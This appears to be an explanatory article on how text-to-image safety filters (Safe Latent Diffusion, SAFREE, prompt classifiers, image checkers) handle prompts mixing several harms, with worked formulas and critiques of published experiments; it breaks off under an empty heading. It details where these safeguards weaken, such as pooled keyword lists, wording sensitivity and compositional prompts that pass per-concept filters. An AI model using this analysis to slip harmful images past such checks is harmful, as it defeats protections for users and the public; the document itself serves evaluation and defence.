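# Prompts that mix several kinds of harm and the safety filters of text-to-image models

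## What is a mixed-harm prompt, and how do safety filters handle it?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the image generator inside ChatGPT. Developers and researchers sort the pictures they want to prevent into harm categories, such as violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. A mixed-harm prompt asks for content from two or more of these categories.

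A prompt that describes a badly wounded person and asks for the scene to be sexual is a simple example of a mixed-harm prompt. It belongs under both violence and sexual content, so it has no natural place in a list of separate categories. One option is to file it under a single category. The prompt collection in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), for instance, has "sexual violence" as a subcategory of "sexual". This keeps the labeling simple, but the main category label omits the violence.

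### From prompt to picture

People who use a commercial image service rarely interact with the model alone. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the generative model from the system around it, which adds text filters before generation and image checkers afterwards. Safeguards can affect what happens to the example prompt at four points: developers can edit the model's weights beforehand, a classifier can refuse the prompt, safety guidance can steer the image as it forms, and a checker can withhold the finished image. A given system may use only some of these.

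The crudest prompt classifier looks for forbidden words, and there is good evidence that this isn't enough. For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Perspective, an automatic scorer of toxic language, rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion produced images that automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate 39% of the time. Newer services use language models instead of word lists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that compares each request with the company's policies and refuses violations before generation starts. A second model then monitors the text and images that go into the generator.

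If the prompt passes, a text encoder converts it into a text embedding, which is a set of numerical vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The embedding represents the prompt to the rest of the model. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) points out that many safeguards that need no retraining act at this step because every prompt enters the generator through it. The injury and the sexual content in the example go into the same embedding.

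Stable Diffusion then builds the picture by removing noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent. The latent starts as pure random noise. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the latent, and the program subtracts a small part of it. Removing all the noise at once would be extremely hard, so the process usually takes around 50 steps. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

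The prompt influences these steps through a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition (in their case, the class of object to draw), by blanking out the condition at random during training. For a text-to-image model the condition is the prompt. At every step the network makes one noise prediction without the prompt and one with it, and the program combines them:

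$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c_p$ is the text embedding of the prompt, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without the prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. At a scale of 7.5, a common setting, the combined prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, so the program pushes far beyond what the network predicted from the prompt alone. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt and a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Higher scales bring pictures closer to the prompt at the price of variety, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(z_t)$, with $s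 = 1 + w$.)

This formula has only one difference term, however many things the prompt asks for. In the example, that term combines the wound, the sexual content and everything harmless in the scene.

Safety guidance means steering generation away from harmful content without retraining the model. A latent-space safeguard changes the noise prediction at each step. The main example, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), adds a third noise prediction based on a written list of unwanted things and steers the image away from it. A text-space safeguard, such as SAFREE, changes the text embedding instead.

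Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning its weights or erasing particular concepts from them. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *When Safety Collides* that this may lower the quality of harmless pictures as well as harmful ones.

The last safeguard is the image checker, a classifier that withholds pictures it flags. Stable Diffusion comes with one, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator on Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion prompts, with examples they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. In a closed service, the operator controls this step. OpenAI, for example, runs its monitor on every output before the user sees it.

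OpenAI's test results suggest that its system would normally treat the two halves of the example prompt quite differently. The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to break its policies. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, returning no image, and produced a safe picture for 10.4%. For violence and gore, it blocked 16.3% and produced a safe picture for 83.1%. Unsafe images got through in well under 1% of cases in both categories. The test set was fixed and labeled automatically, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 89% and 16% is large. The results don't show how the system handles a prompt that belongs to both categories, because none of OpenAI's nine policy rows covers prompts that break two policies at once.

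A safeguard that blocks mixed-harm prompts only has to recognise one of the harms. If the prompt classifier detects the sexual content but misses the wound, the user still gets no image. Safety guidance and edited weights correct the image instead of blocking it, so they have to deal with every harm in the prompt, and they fail if they remove the nudity but leave the gore.

### The usual seven categories

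Much of the research takes its categories from I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which is the set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. It has seven:

- hate
- harassment
- violence
- self-harm
- sexual content
- shocking images
- illegal activity

Park and colleagues call these the standard unsafe categories for this kind of work, and Xiang and colleagues use them too.

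To build I2P, Schramowski and colleagues wrote 26 keywords and phrases to describe the seven categories, searched Lexica for each one, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images from each search. Lexica ranks images by how closely they resemble the search phrase according to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A prompt's category therefore mostly shows which search found it. No one judged whether the prompt involved only that kind of harm. Some prompts turned up under several keywords, and after merging the duplicates the researchers assigned each prompt to at least one category, so I2P allows mixed-harm prompts, though its designers did not set out to collect them.

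Other lists divide harms differently. OpenAI's nine categories include extremism and political content. Zhang and colleagues reduced ten categories to six, partly because their reviewers could not agree whether religious defamation was hate, harassment or humiliation. Some prompts therefore look mixed only because two categories overlap. A prompt for injury and sexual content, however, asks for two plainly different things. This is harder for a safeguard that corrects pictures, since there is no reason to expect that removing the injury would also remove the sexual content, or the reverse.

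### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Research on "multiple harms" in image generation covers three different situations, and results from one often sound as if they apply to the others.

A mixed-harm prompt is a user's request that contains several harms. Park and colleagues come close to testing such prompts directly. They ran 379 I2P prompts and had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) judge whether each of the seven harms was present in each picture. Each prompt may involve more than one category but need not, so an average over the set combines mixed-harm prompts with ordinary ones.

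A multi-category safeguard, which is meant to suppress several harms at once, can also be applied to a prompt that contains only one. Xiang and colleagues ran SLD on sexual prompts and got harmful images more often with the keywords for all seven categories than with the sexual keyword alone. The best measurements in the field are of this kind, because the experimenter can hold the prompts fixed and change only the list of categories.

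The remaining situation is compositional unsafety, in which harm arises only when individually harmless elements come together. A syringe is an ordinary medical object and white powder could be flour, but a picture with both suggests drug use. Zhang and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $F(x) = 1$ mean that $x$ is safe and $F(x) = 0$ that it is unsafe, and let $G(v_1 \oplus v_2)$ be the image that the system makes from two concepts together. A pair is compositionally unsafe when

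$$F(v_1) = 1, \quad F(v_2) = 1, \quad F\big(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)\big) = 0.$$

They count a case only if both concepts actually appear in the image, so that a model isn't scored as safe just because it failed to draw what the user asked for. Combining input images can also produce harm. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, includes a test with a photograph of someone washing a puppy with pet shampoo, a photograph of a bleach bottle, and an instruction to replace the shampoo bottle with the bleach bottle.

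Evidence about one of these situations can't stand in for evidence about the rest. Suppose a safeguard finds the most relevant category for each prompt and corrects only that one. This policy is right for single-harm prompts and will test well on them. On the wounded-and-sexual prompt, it leaves one harm without a targeted correction, and the single-harm results don't show how often that harm survives. Single-harm results could also understate how well a safeguard handles mixed prompts. A safeguard with seven categories might do badly on sexual prompts because six of its categories are irrelevant, but less badly when two of the seven apply. That is speculation, but the single-harm experiments can't rule it out.

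Mixed-harm prompts differ even more from compositional unsafety. A mixed-harm prompt contains at least one part that is objectionable by itself, which a filter that checks categories one by one can detect. Neither the syringe nor the powder is objectionable by itself, so such a filter finds nothing. According to Zhang and colleagues, a text filter that evaluates concepts separately passes both, an image filter finds only ordinary objects, and a checker that compares the prompt with the image needs social and cultural knowledge to spot the problem. A filter could therefore catch every prompt that openly mixes injury and sex and still pass every case like the syringe and powder, so failing on those cases is no reason to think it misses open mixtures.

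### How researchers count harmful images

Most results in this field are given as a harmful rate, the share of generated images that a chosen detector flags as harmful. If the detector flags 390 of 1,000 images, the harmful rate is 39%. Some papers call this the attack success rate, and Xiang and colleagues use both names. The choice of detector can affect this rate as much as the choice of safeguard, and two detectors are especially common.

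NudeNet detects body parts in an image and returns a label, a confidence score and a position for each one. The labels in NudeNet's *Lightweight Nudity Detection* distinguish exposed parts from covered ones, but NudeNet has no label for blood or weapons. Researchers decide which labels count. In the SLD experiments, Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and let other provocative images pass.

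Q16 detects a much wider range of inappropriate content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP. They tuned it with 2,941 images that 2,716 annotators had rated for moral content, treating the badly rated images as inappropriate and the well rated ones as counterexamples. The name refers to the sixteenth question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". The I2P prompts are based on a definition of inappropriate content taken from the same question.

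Q16 was designed to flag everything that might be a problem in a large dataset for a person to review, even if that meant many false alarms. It flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. When researchers use it to score a safeguard, nobody reviews the results, and each false alarm counts as a failure. In the SLD paper, the strongest setting reduced the harmful rate on I2P to 9%, and Schramowski and colleagues put the detectors' false-positive rate at roughly the same level. Much of what remained may therefore have been harmless, and a difference of one or two percentage points between safeguards near that rate means little.

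Xiang and colleagues, like the SLD paper, run both detectors and count an image as harmful if either one flags it. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) is stricter for its "sexual violence" prompts, counting an image as harmful only if a label for suggestive content and at least one of seven labels for violence, such as blood or a knife in someone's hand, both pass their thresholds. If a safeguard covers up the wounded person in the example but leaves the wound, the 2024 rule counts the picture as harmless, while the either-detector rule still counts it as harmful if Q16 flags the image because of the blood.

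## Why can guarding against every harm at once weaken protection against each?

A safeguard against several kinds of harm needs a description of everything it should prevent. SLD uses a list of 20 words and phrases, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". A longer list can give less protection than a shorter one. When Xiang and colleagues tested SLD on sexual prompts, 3.2% of the images were harmful with the sexual keywords alone and 48.8% with the full list.

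How this happens depends on how the safeguard turns its list into a correction, and SLD and SAFREE do that very differently.

### How SLD steers away from its list

Besides the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, SLD makes a third from its list of keywords. This one shows how the latent would change if the user had asked for the things on the list, and SLD pushes the other way:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

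Here $c_S$ is the text embedding of the list, and $\mu$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that SLD sets separately for each number in the latent. When $\mu = 0$ everywhere, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance.

The weight is there to limit the correction to places where the prompt seems to be heading toward the list. SLD takes the prompted prediction minus the prediction for the list. If the result reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the weight is 0 and SLD leaves that number alone. Otherwise SLD multiplies the size of the gap by a large safety scale, $s_S$, and caps the result at 1. (The formula that Schramowski and colleagues print takes a maximum where a cap needs a minimum, but their text describes a cap.)

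Suppose again that the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, and that it predicts 0.30 for the list. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.50. SLD's "strong" setting has a threshold of 0.025 and a safety scale of 2,000. The gap is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, which is below the threshold, and 2,000 × 0.06 is far above 1, so the weight is 1. That makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the new prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) = −0.25. SLD therefore moves the number below 0.20, whereas ordinary guidance moves it above. If the network had predicted 0.10 for the list, the gap would have been 0.14, which is above the threshold, so the number would have stayed at 0.50.

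Two other controls work across steps. A warm-up period leaves the first few steps uncorrected so that the picture's composition can form, and momentum carries part of each correction into the next step, which strengthens corrections that point the same way over several steps. Schramowski and colleagues combine these controls into four settings. The weakest usually removes superficial blood but not severe injuries. On nude figures, they saw the medium setting add something like a bikini and the stronger settings add something more like a dress.

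The "maximum" setting has no warm-up, a threshold of 1.0 and a safety scale of 5,000. A threshold that high excludes very little, and any gap bigger than 0.0002 reaches the cap. The weight is therefore close to 1 almost everywhere, and without the momentum term the formula simplifies to

$$\bar{\epsilon} \approx \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)\big).$$

This is almost the same as a negative prompt, a common feature of image generators in which the user lists what should not appear. A negative prompt has the same difference term but starts from $\epsilon(z_t, c_S)$ instead of $\epsilon(z_t)$. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two often produce similar images, although the negative prompt left 18% of images harmful on I2P, twice as many as SLD did at its maximum setting.

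Xiang and colleagues use SLD at its maximum setting, where it subtracts nearly everything the network predicts for the list, almost regardless of whether the list is related to the prompt.

SLD also processes all the keywords together. In MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion safe*, the documentation for one version of SLD, the default description is a single sentence that begins "an image showing hate, harassment, violence" and continues through the other keywords. The text encoder turns this sentence into one embedding, and the network makes one prediction from it, so SLD never computes a separate correction for each category.

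### How SAFREE edits the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the text embedding and makes no noise prediction for harmful text. It first turns each unwanted concept into a vector. For nudity, the concepts might be "sexual acts" and "pornography". These vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$, and the harmful subspace is everything that can be made by combining the columns. With one concept the subspace is a line, and with two it is usually a plane.

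SAFREE then looks for the tokens that bring the prompt close to this subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the remaining tokens, and measures the distance from that average to the subspace. If leaving out a token increases the distance, that token was probably pulling the prompt toward harm. SAFREE flags a token when the distance without it is more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens.

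For the flagged tokens only, it replaces the embedding $p$ with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p, \qquad P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top.$$

The matrix $P_C$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the harmful subspace, so $I - P_C$ keeps everything else. If the harmful direction is (1, 0) and a flagged token is (0.6, 0.8), this step leaves (0, 0.8). The other matrix, $P_I$, keeps the result within the space of the original prompt, so the network still receives input resembling normal text. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing flagged tokens with empty ones, but that reduced picture quality.

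SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some of the steps and the original prompt for the rest. It uses the edited embedding for more steps when the projected embedding differs more from the original. With the published settings, this comes to roughly five to nine steps. During those steps, SAFREE also dampens some of the coarse features inside the network.

This can work well for a single kind of harm. Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE reduced the rate of nude images from 17.8% to 3.4% on I2P prompts.

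### Harmful conflict

Xiang and colleagues define a category's safety direction as the correction that its keywords would produce alone. A harmful conflict, in their terms, occurs when a safeguard applies several categories together and their safety directions are inconsistent. The directions may overlap only partially, oppose each other or cancel out. This definition is broad, since any two directions that aren't identical will overlap only partially. The amount of protection lost is more important in practice, and Xiang and colleagues describe two ways it can be lost.

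The first is steering by the wrong category, which they call safety misalignment degradation. Imagine a latent with only two numbers, where the direction toward sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction toward hate is (−0.3, 0.954). Both have length 1, and they point slightly away from each other. On a sexual prompt, the safeguard should push along (−1, 0). A safeguard that has only the hate keywords pushes along (0.3, −0.954) instead. This makes the picture less hateful, which the prompt didn't require, and the 0.3 makes it slightly more sexual.

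The second problem is dilution, or safety averaging degradation. If a safeguard averages the same two directions, it steers away from (0.35, 0.477). Its push away from sexual content falls from 1 to 0.35, because averaging halves the sexual direction and the hate direction, which points partly the opposite way, cancels some of the remaining half.

To see whether real categories behave like this, Xiang and colleagues computed each category's safety direction at several points during generation. They plotted the directions in three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The directions spread out, some opposite to others, and their arrangement changed from step to step. The directions of SAFREE's changes to the text embedding also diverged when plotted the same way.

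I would be an overstatement to conclude from these plots that the categories really oppose each other.

The latent has thousands of numbers, and showing vectors that long on only three axes can misrepresent the angles between them. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average of the vectors first, which forces some arrows to point in opposing directions even if all the originals pointed roughly the same way.

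### The experiment

Harmful rates provide better evidence. Xiang and colleagues took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a prompt collection for testing text-to-video models, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5. Between runs, they changed only the categories in SLD's list. They used NudeNet to check the images from the sexual prompts, counting an image as harmful if any exposed body part scored above 0.5, and Q16 to check the images from the violent prompts.

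| Categories in SLD's list | Harmful rate, sexual prompts (%) | Harmful rate, violent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguard) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven | 48.8 | 13.6 |

These are tests of a multi-category safeguard on single-harm prompts. None of the rates is for a mixed-harm prompt.

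SLD works very well on both kinds of prompt when given the matching category. With the wrong category, it does little for the sexual prompts, where the three mismatched keyword lists leave between 59.4% and 72.4% of images harmful. A wrong category can still help with the violent prompts, where even the sexual keywords halve the harmful rate, from 52.8% to 26.4%.

The most striking claim is that the hate keywords made things worse than no safeguard, at 72.4% against 67.2%. That difference is too small to be sure of, because with 500 images in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of five or six percentage points between rates of this size. Using the same prompts in both groups may narrow that range. Xiang and colleagues also describe the 64.6% for illegal activity as an increase, but it is below the unguarded rate.

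Dilution is much clearer. Expanding the keyword list from sexual content to all seven categories raises the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 3.2% to 48.8% (from 16 to 244 of 500 images). Adding only the hate keywords raises it only to 5.8%. On violent prompts, the full list leaves 13.6% of images harmful, about twice the 6.2% with the violence keywords alone but far less than with no safeguard.

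The researchers repeated the test with two other versions of the list. One contained only seven category names, and the other had 42 more detailed terms that a GPT model had written. They also ran it with SAFREE and with Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different kind of network. The results for sexual prompts were:

| Test | No safeguard | Sexual | Hate | Hate and sexual | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
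| SLD, 20 keywords | 67.2 | 3.2 | 72.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| SLD, 7 keywords | 67.2 | 12.2 | 72.7 | 18.6 | 42.9 |
| SLD, 42 keywords | 67.2 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 32.6 | 72.6 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

In every row, the sexual category does best alone, and adding hate or all the other categories makes it worse. This part of the finding holds up well. The evidence that the hate keywords do harm is weaker, because with 42 keywords the hate list does about as well as no safeguard, and slightly better on Stable Diffusion 3.

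The loss of protection also varies widely. SAFREE offers almost no protection against sexual images when it covers all seven categories, while on Stable Diffusion 3 the full list still removes nearly two thirds of them. With the 42-keyword list, covering all seven categories works slightly better than covering only hate and sexual content, so the loss doesn't always grow with the number of categories.

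On violent prompts, the full list again did worse than the violence keywords in every repeat, but usually by less. With seven keywords, the harmful rate was 14.2% for the full list against 12.2% for the violence keywords. The rates were 26.6% against 22.0% for SAFREE, 24.0% against 22.8% on Stable Diffusion 3, and 13.6% against 5.8% with the 42-keyword list. For the 42-keyword list, the violent-prompt rates for "hate and sexual" and "all seven" are identical to the 20-keyword rates. That would be an odd coincidence between separate runs, so those two numbers deserve less weight.

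### Measuring how much of a category survives

Harmful rates show that protection drops when a safeguard pools its categories, but they don't show why. To connect the drop to the safety directions, Xiang and colleagues define a category-wise directional retention ratio. Let $g$ be the pooled safety direction at one step and $g_k$ the direction for category $k$. They first scale $g_k$ to length 1, which gives $\tilde{g}_k = g_k / \|g_k\|$. They then project $g$ onto it, attach a plus or minus sign for agreement or opposition, and divide by the length of $g$:

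$$R_k = \frac{\operatorname{sign}\big(\langle g, \tilde{g}_k\rangle\big)\,\big\|\langle g, \tilde{g}_k\rangle\,\tilde{g}_k\big\|}{\|g\|}$$

This is less complicated than it looks. Because $\tilde{g}_k$ has length 1, the norm in the numerator is just the absolute value of $\langle g, \tilde{g}_k\rangle$, and multiplying by the sign gives back $\langle g, \tilde{g}_k\rangle$ itself. So

$$R_k = \frac{\langle g, \tilde{g}_k\rangle}{\|g\|} = \frac{\langle g, g_k\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_k\|} = \cos\theta_k,$$

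where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the pooled direction and the category's own. A ratio of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative value means they oppose each other.

In the two-number example, the pooled direction (0.35, 0.477) has length 0.59. Its projection onto the sexual direction is 0.35, so the retention ratio is 0.35 / 0.59, or about 0.59. The ratio for hate is also 0.59. The two ratios add up to more than 1, so despite the name, a retention ratio can't be the share of the pooled direction that comes from a category.

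The push away from sexual content fell from 1 to 0.35, partly because the pooled direction turned away from the sexual one and partly because it became shorter. The ratio also leaves out the loss from shortening, because a cosine measures only the angle between the two directions.

Xiang and colleagues found that, on sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual category was notably lower than for other categories and fluctuated over the steps. This fits the dilution account, but averaging too many categories can produce a low ratio even if no two of them conflict. If seven directions of length 1 were all perpendicular, so that none interfered with another, averaging them would still reduce the push along each one to 1/7, or about 0.14, and every ratio would be about 0.38.

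There is also some doubt about which directions the ratios describe. The supplement defines a category's safety direction as the prediction for its keywords minus the prediction for the user's prompt, but SLD's formula subtracts the prediction made without any prompt. Under the supplement's definition, every category's direction includes the same contribution from the user's prompt, which changes the angles between the directions.

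### Is it really averaging?

Xiang and colleagues write in their abstract that existing methods average harmful zones across categories. For SLD this is an interpretation, because the program joins the keywords into one text, and the network's prediction for "hate, sexual" isn't necessarily halfway between its predictions for "hate" and "sexual". The text encoder processes each word in the context of the words before it, and the network that uses the result is also nonlinear.

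The three keyword lists suggest that wording matters as much as the number of categories. Sexual terms make up about one in seven entries in both the 7-keyword and the 42-keyword lists. If SLD averaged its keywords, both lists should dilute the sexual direction by similar amounts, but the 7-keyword list leaves 42.9% of the sexual images and the 42-keyword list leaves 25.8%. The longer list includes explicit terms such as "pornography", which may be easier for the model to turn into a useful correction. The violence category is also sensitive to wording. On sexual prompts, it left 59.4% harmful with the 20-keyword list and 32.9% with the 7-keyword list.

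A looser version of the dilution account still fits much of the data. About half of SLD's 20 keywords concern violence or suffering, including "blood", "weapons", "brutality" and "cruelty", while only two, "sexual" and "nudity", are plainly sexual. The full list should therefore describe violent pictures better than sexual ones. This would explain why using it weakens protection so much on sexual prompts and relatively little on violent ones, even if the categories don't oppose each other.

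Pooling the concepts raises SAFREE's harmful rate on sexual prompts from 32.6% to 63.0%. Cancellation can't explain this, at least not in the projection step. Each extra concept adds a column to the matrix, which can only enlarge the subspace that SAFREE removes from a flagged token, so pooling should remove more of the prompt. The step that chooses which tokens to edit is a more likely cause. SAFREE flags a token only if it stands out from the others by more than 1%, and a sexual word may stand out less when the subspace also covers violence, hate and drugs. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many tokens SAFREE flagged in each run, so this explanation is a guess.

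The full list can also work well on sexual prompts. When Schramowski and colleagues ran SLD's maximum setting with all 20 keywords on the sexual prompts in I2P, the rate of harmful images fell from 35% to 6%. They used a slightly older version of Stable Diffusion and a narrower definition of nudity, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. I2P prompts often produce sexual images without explicitly requesting them, whereas the T2VSafetyBench categories include pornography. A diluted correction may be enough to prevent nudity that a prompt only makes likely, but too weak when the prompt explicitly requests it.

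The results on violent prompts are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that pooling does damage. Combining the directions for hate and sexual content leaves 20.4% of images harmful, compared with 34.6% for hate alone and 26.4% for sexual content alone. If two mismatched directions mainly cancelled each other, combining them should not have helped. The full list leaves 13.6% harmful, less than any mismatched category. Across both kinds of prompt and all five tests, it beats every mismatched category in nine cases out of ten. The exception is the 7-keyword list on sexual prompts, where the violence keyword did better.

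When a prompt's category of harm is known, the matching keywords therefore work best, but when it isn't, the full list is usually safer than a wrong guess. A smaller list may work better than either the full list or a single category. For an even mix of the sexual and violent prompts, SLD's average harmful rate would be 31.2% with all seven categories, 14.8% with the sexual keywords alone and 13.1% with hate and sexual content. Adding hate raises the rate by 2.6 percentage points on the sexual prompts and lowers it by 6 on the violent ones. The full list might still work better on prompts about self-harm or drugs, which this test left out. Xiang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by having the safeguard pick one category at each step.

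## Is there a single "unsafe" region that a filter could remove?

SLD and SAFREE, a safeguard by Yoon and colleagues, both use one fixed description of harm for every prompt. That makes sense if harmful meanings sit together in one region of the text embedding space, because a filter could then remove that region and leave the rest alone. Park and colleagues looked for such a region in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and concluded that there isn't one.

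For a filter to work by removing a single "unsafe" region, that region would have to contain harmful meanings of every kind, including terms that nobody listed when building the filter, and removing it would have to leave harmless meanings intact. Park and colleagues argue that a small region would miss some harmful meanings and that removing a large one would also remove harmless meanings. Their evidence for the second claim is more convincing.

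They had ChatGPT write 30 words or short phrases for each of the seven I2P categories. The violence list includes "stabbing" and "armed conflict". They also collected six lists of general benign terms on subjects such as food and animals, and five lists on harmless subjects that border on harmful ones: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and butchery and wildlife. The encoder turned each term into a single vector of 768 numbers.

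### Do the harmful categories overlap?

We can picture each term as an arrow starting from the corner of a room. If all the arrows for one category lie almost flat on the floor, two directions describe nearly all of them, and the floor is that category's subspace. Park and colleagues chose the directions that best described each category's actual embeddings, and averaged their results over subspaces with 4 to 12 directions.

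Now suppose that the arrows for another category lie on a wall. The floor and the wall share the line where they meet, and their other directions are perpendicular. Principal angles describe this relationship. To find them, take one direction from each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible, then repeat with directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For the floor and the wall, the angles are 0° and 90°. The overlap of two subspaces $U$ and $V$ with $k$ directions each is the average squared cosine of these angles:

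$$\operatorname{ov}(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_j$$

The floor and the wall have an overlap of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Overlap ranges from 0 for completely perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two planes in a room always share a line, but in 768 dimensions, subspaces can have almost no overlap.

| Categories compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
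| Unrelated benign categories | 0.021 |
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |
| Random subspaces (expected value) | about 0.01 |

Park and colleagues included the dog breeds as an example of a coherent family. By this measure, the unsafe categories resemble unrelated subjects much more than they resemble such a family. An overlap of 0.028 means that removing one category's subspace would remove only about 3% of what lies in another's. Even the dog breeds overlap by less than 8%, so closely related categories also mostly use separate directions.

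Before fitting these subspaces, Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average embedding, so the overlap compares how the terms differ from one another within their categories. If all 210 unsafe terms contained the same "unsafe" component, the subtraction would remove it, and the overlap could still be near zero. The result is therefore good evidence against a shared pattern of variation, but it doesn't rule out a shared unsafe direction.

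Some of the 21 pairs of categories may also be more closely related than the average. "Kidnapping" is on both the violence and illegal-activity lists, and violence probably has more in common with shocking images than with hate.

Park and colleagues also checked how much a category's subspace depends on the choice of words. They drew two separate samples from the same unsafe category and compared the resulting subspaces. The average overlap was 0.342 with 5 terms in each sample, 0.563 with 10 and 0.646 with 20. Benign categories were slightly more stable, at 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728. A developer who picks different words for the same harm may therefore end up removing quite different directions. This fits the SLD experiments, in which the wording of the list had a large effect on the harmful rate. (Two separate samples of 20 can't come from a list of 30, so either the samples shared terms,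 which would inflate the last figure for each group, or Park and colleagues drew on longer lists.)

### Does a region fitted to six harms cover the seventh?

Leaving out a whole category tests coverage more directly. Park and colleagues fitted a subspace to the terms of six categories and measured how much of the seventh it captured. They define a term's coverage as the share of its vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. For example, if the subspace is the first axis, the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 0.36. They divided the average coverage for the omitted category by the average for the other six. A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace captures a new kind of harm about as well as the harms it was fitted to.

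The ratio was far below 1 and differed from category to category. Adding directions to the subspace didn't close the gap. So a developer who lists violence, hate and four other harms can't count on removing sexual content as a side effect.

However, some of this gap would appear even if the words had nothing to do with harm, because a subspace fits the terms used to compute it better than it fits new ones. It would have been fairer to compare the omitted category with new terms from the six included categories, or to run the same test on benign categories. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from real differences between harms.

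### How many directions would a filter have to remove?

Effective rank measures how widely a set of vectors spreads out. Picture the terms as a cloud of points. A needle-shaped cloud varies along one direction, a pancake along two and a ball along three. If $p_j$ is the share of the total spread (measured by squared distance) along the cloud's $j$-th main direction, then

$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big).$$

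*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that the effective rank is exactly $K$ when $K$ directions have equal shares and the others have none. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9, because the cloud extends mostly along one direction but has some width in the other two.

Park and colleagues found an effective rank of about 22 for a single unsafe category and 187 for all seven categories pooled. They conclude that a filter would have to remove many directions to cover the pooled terms.

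That seems right for these lists, but 187 isn't the number of directions in some natural "unsafe region". Under the definition in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), effective rank can't exceed ordinary rank. After subtracting the average, 30 terms can vary along at most 29 directions and 210 terms along at most 209. Both results are fairly close to these limits, so they depend heavily on the length of the lists. A longer list of harmful terms would probably have an effective rank above 187, and 210 assorted household words might come close to it. Park and colleagues don't give an effective rank for their benign lists, which would have settled this.

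The two numbers also don't quite fit together. By the formula above, the effective rank of the pooled categories can't exceed the sum of their separate effective ranks plus 6 for the differences between the seven category averages. Seven categories at 22 each therefore allow at most about 160. The two calculations may have used different definitions, since researchers sometimes compute the shares from plain distances instead of squared ones, which gives higher values. Either way, both figures are rough, but they support the weaker claim that harmful words aren't confined to a handful of directions.

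### Harmless terms near the boundary

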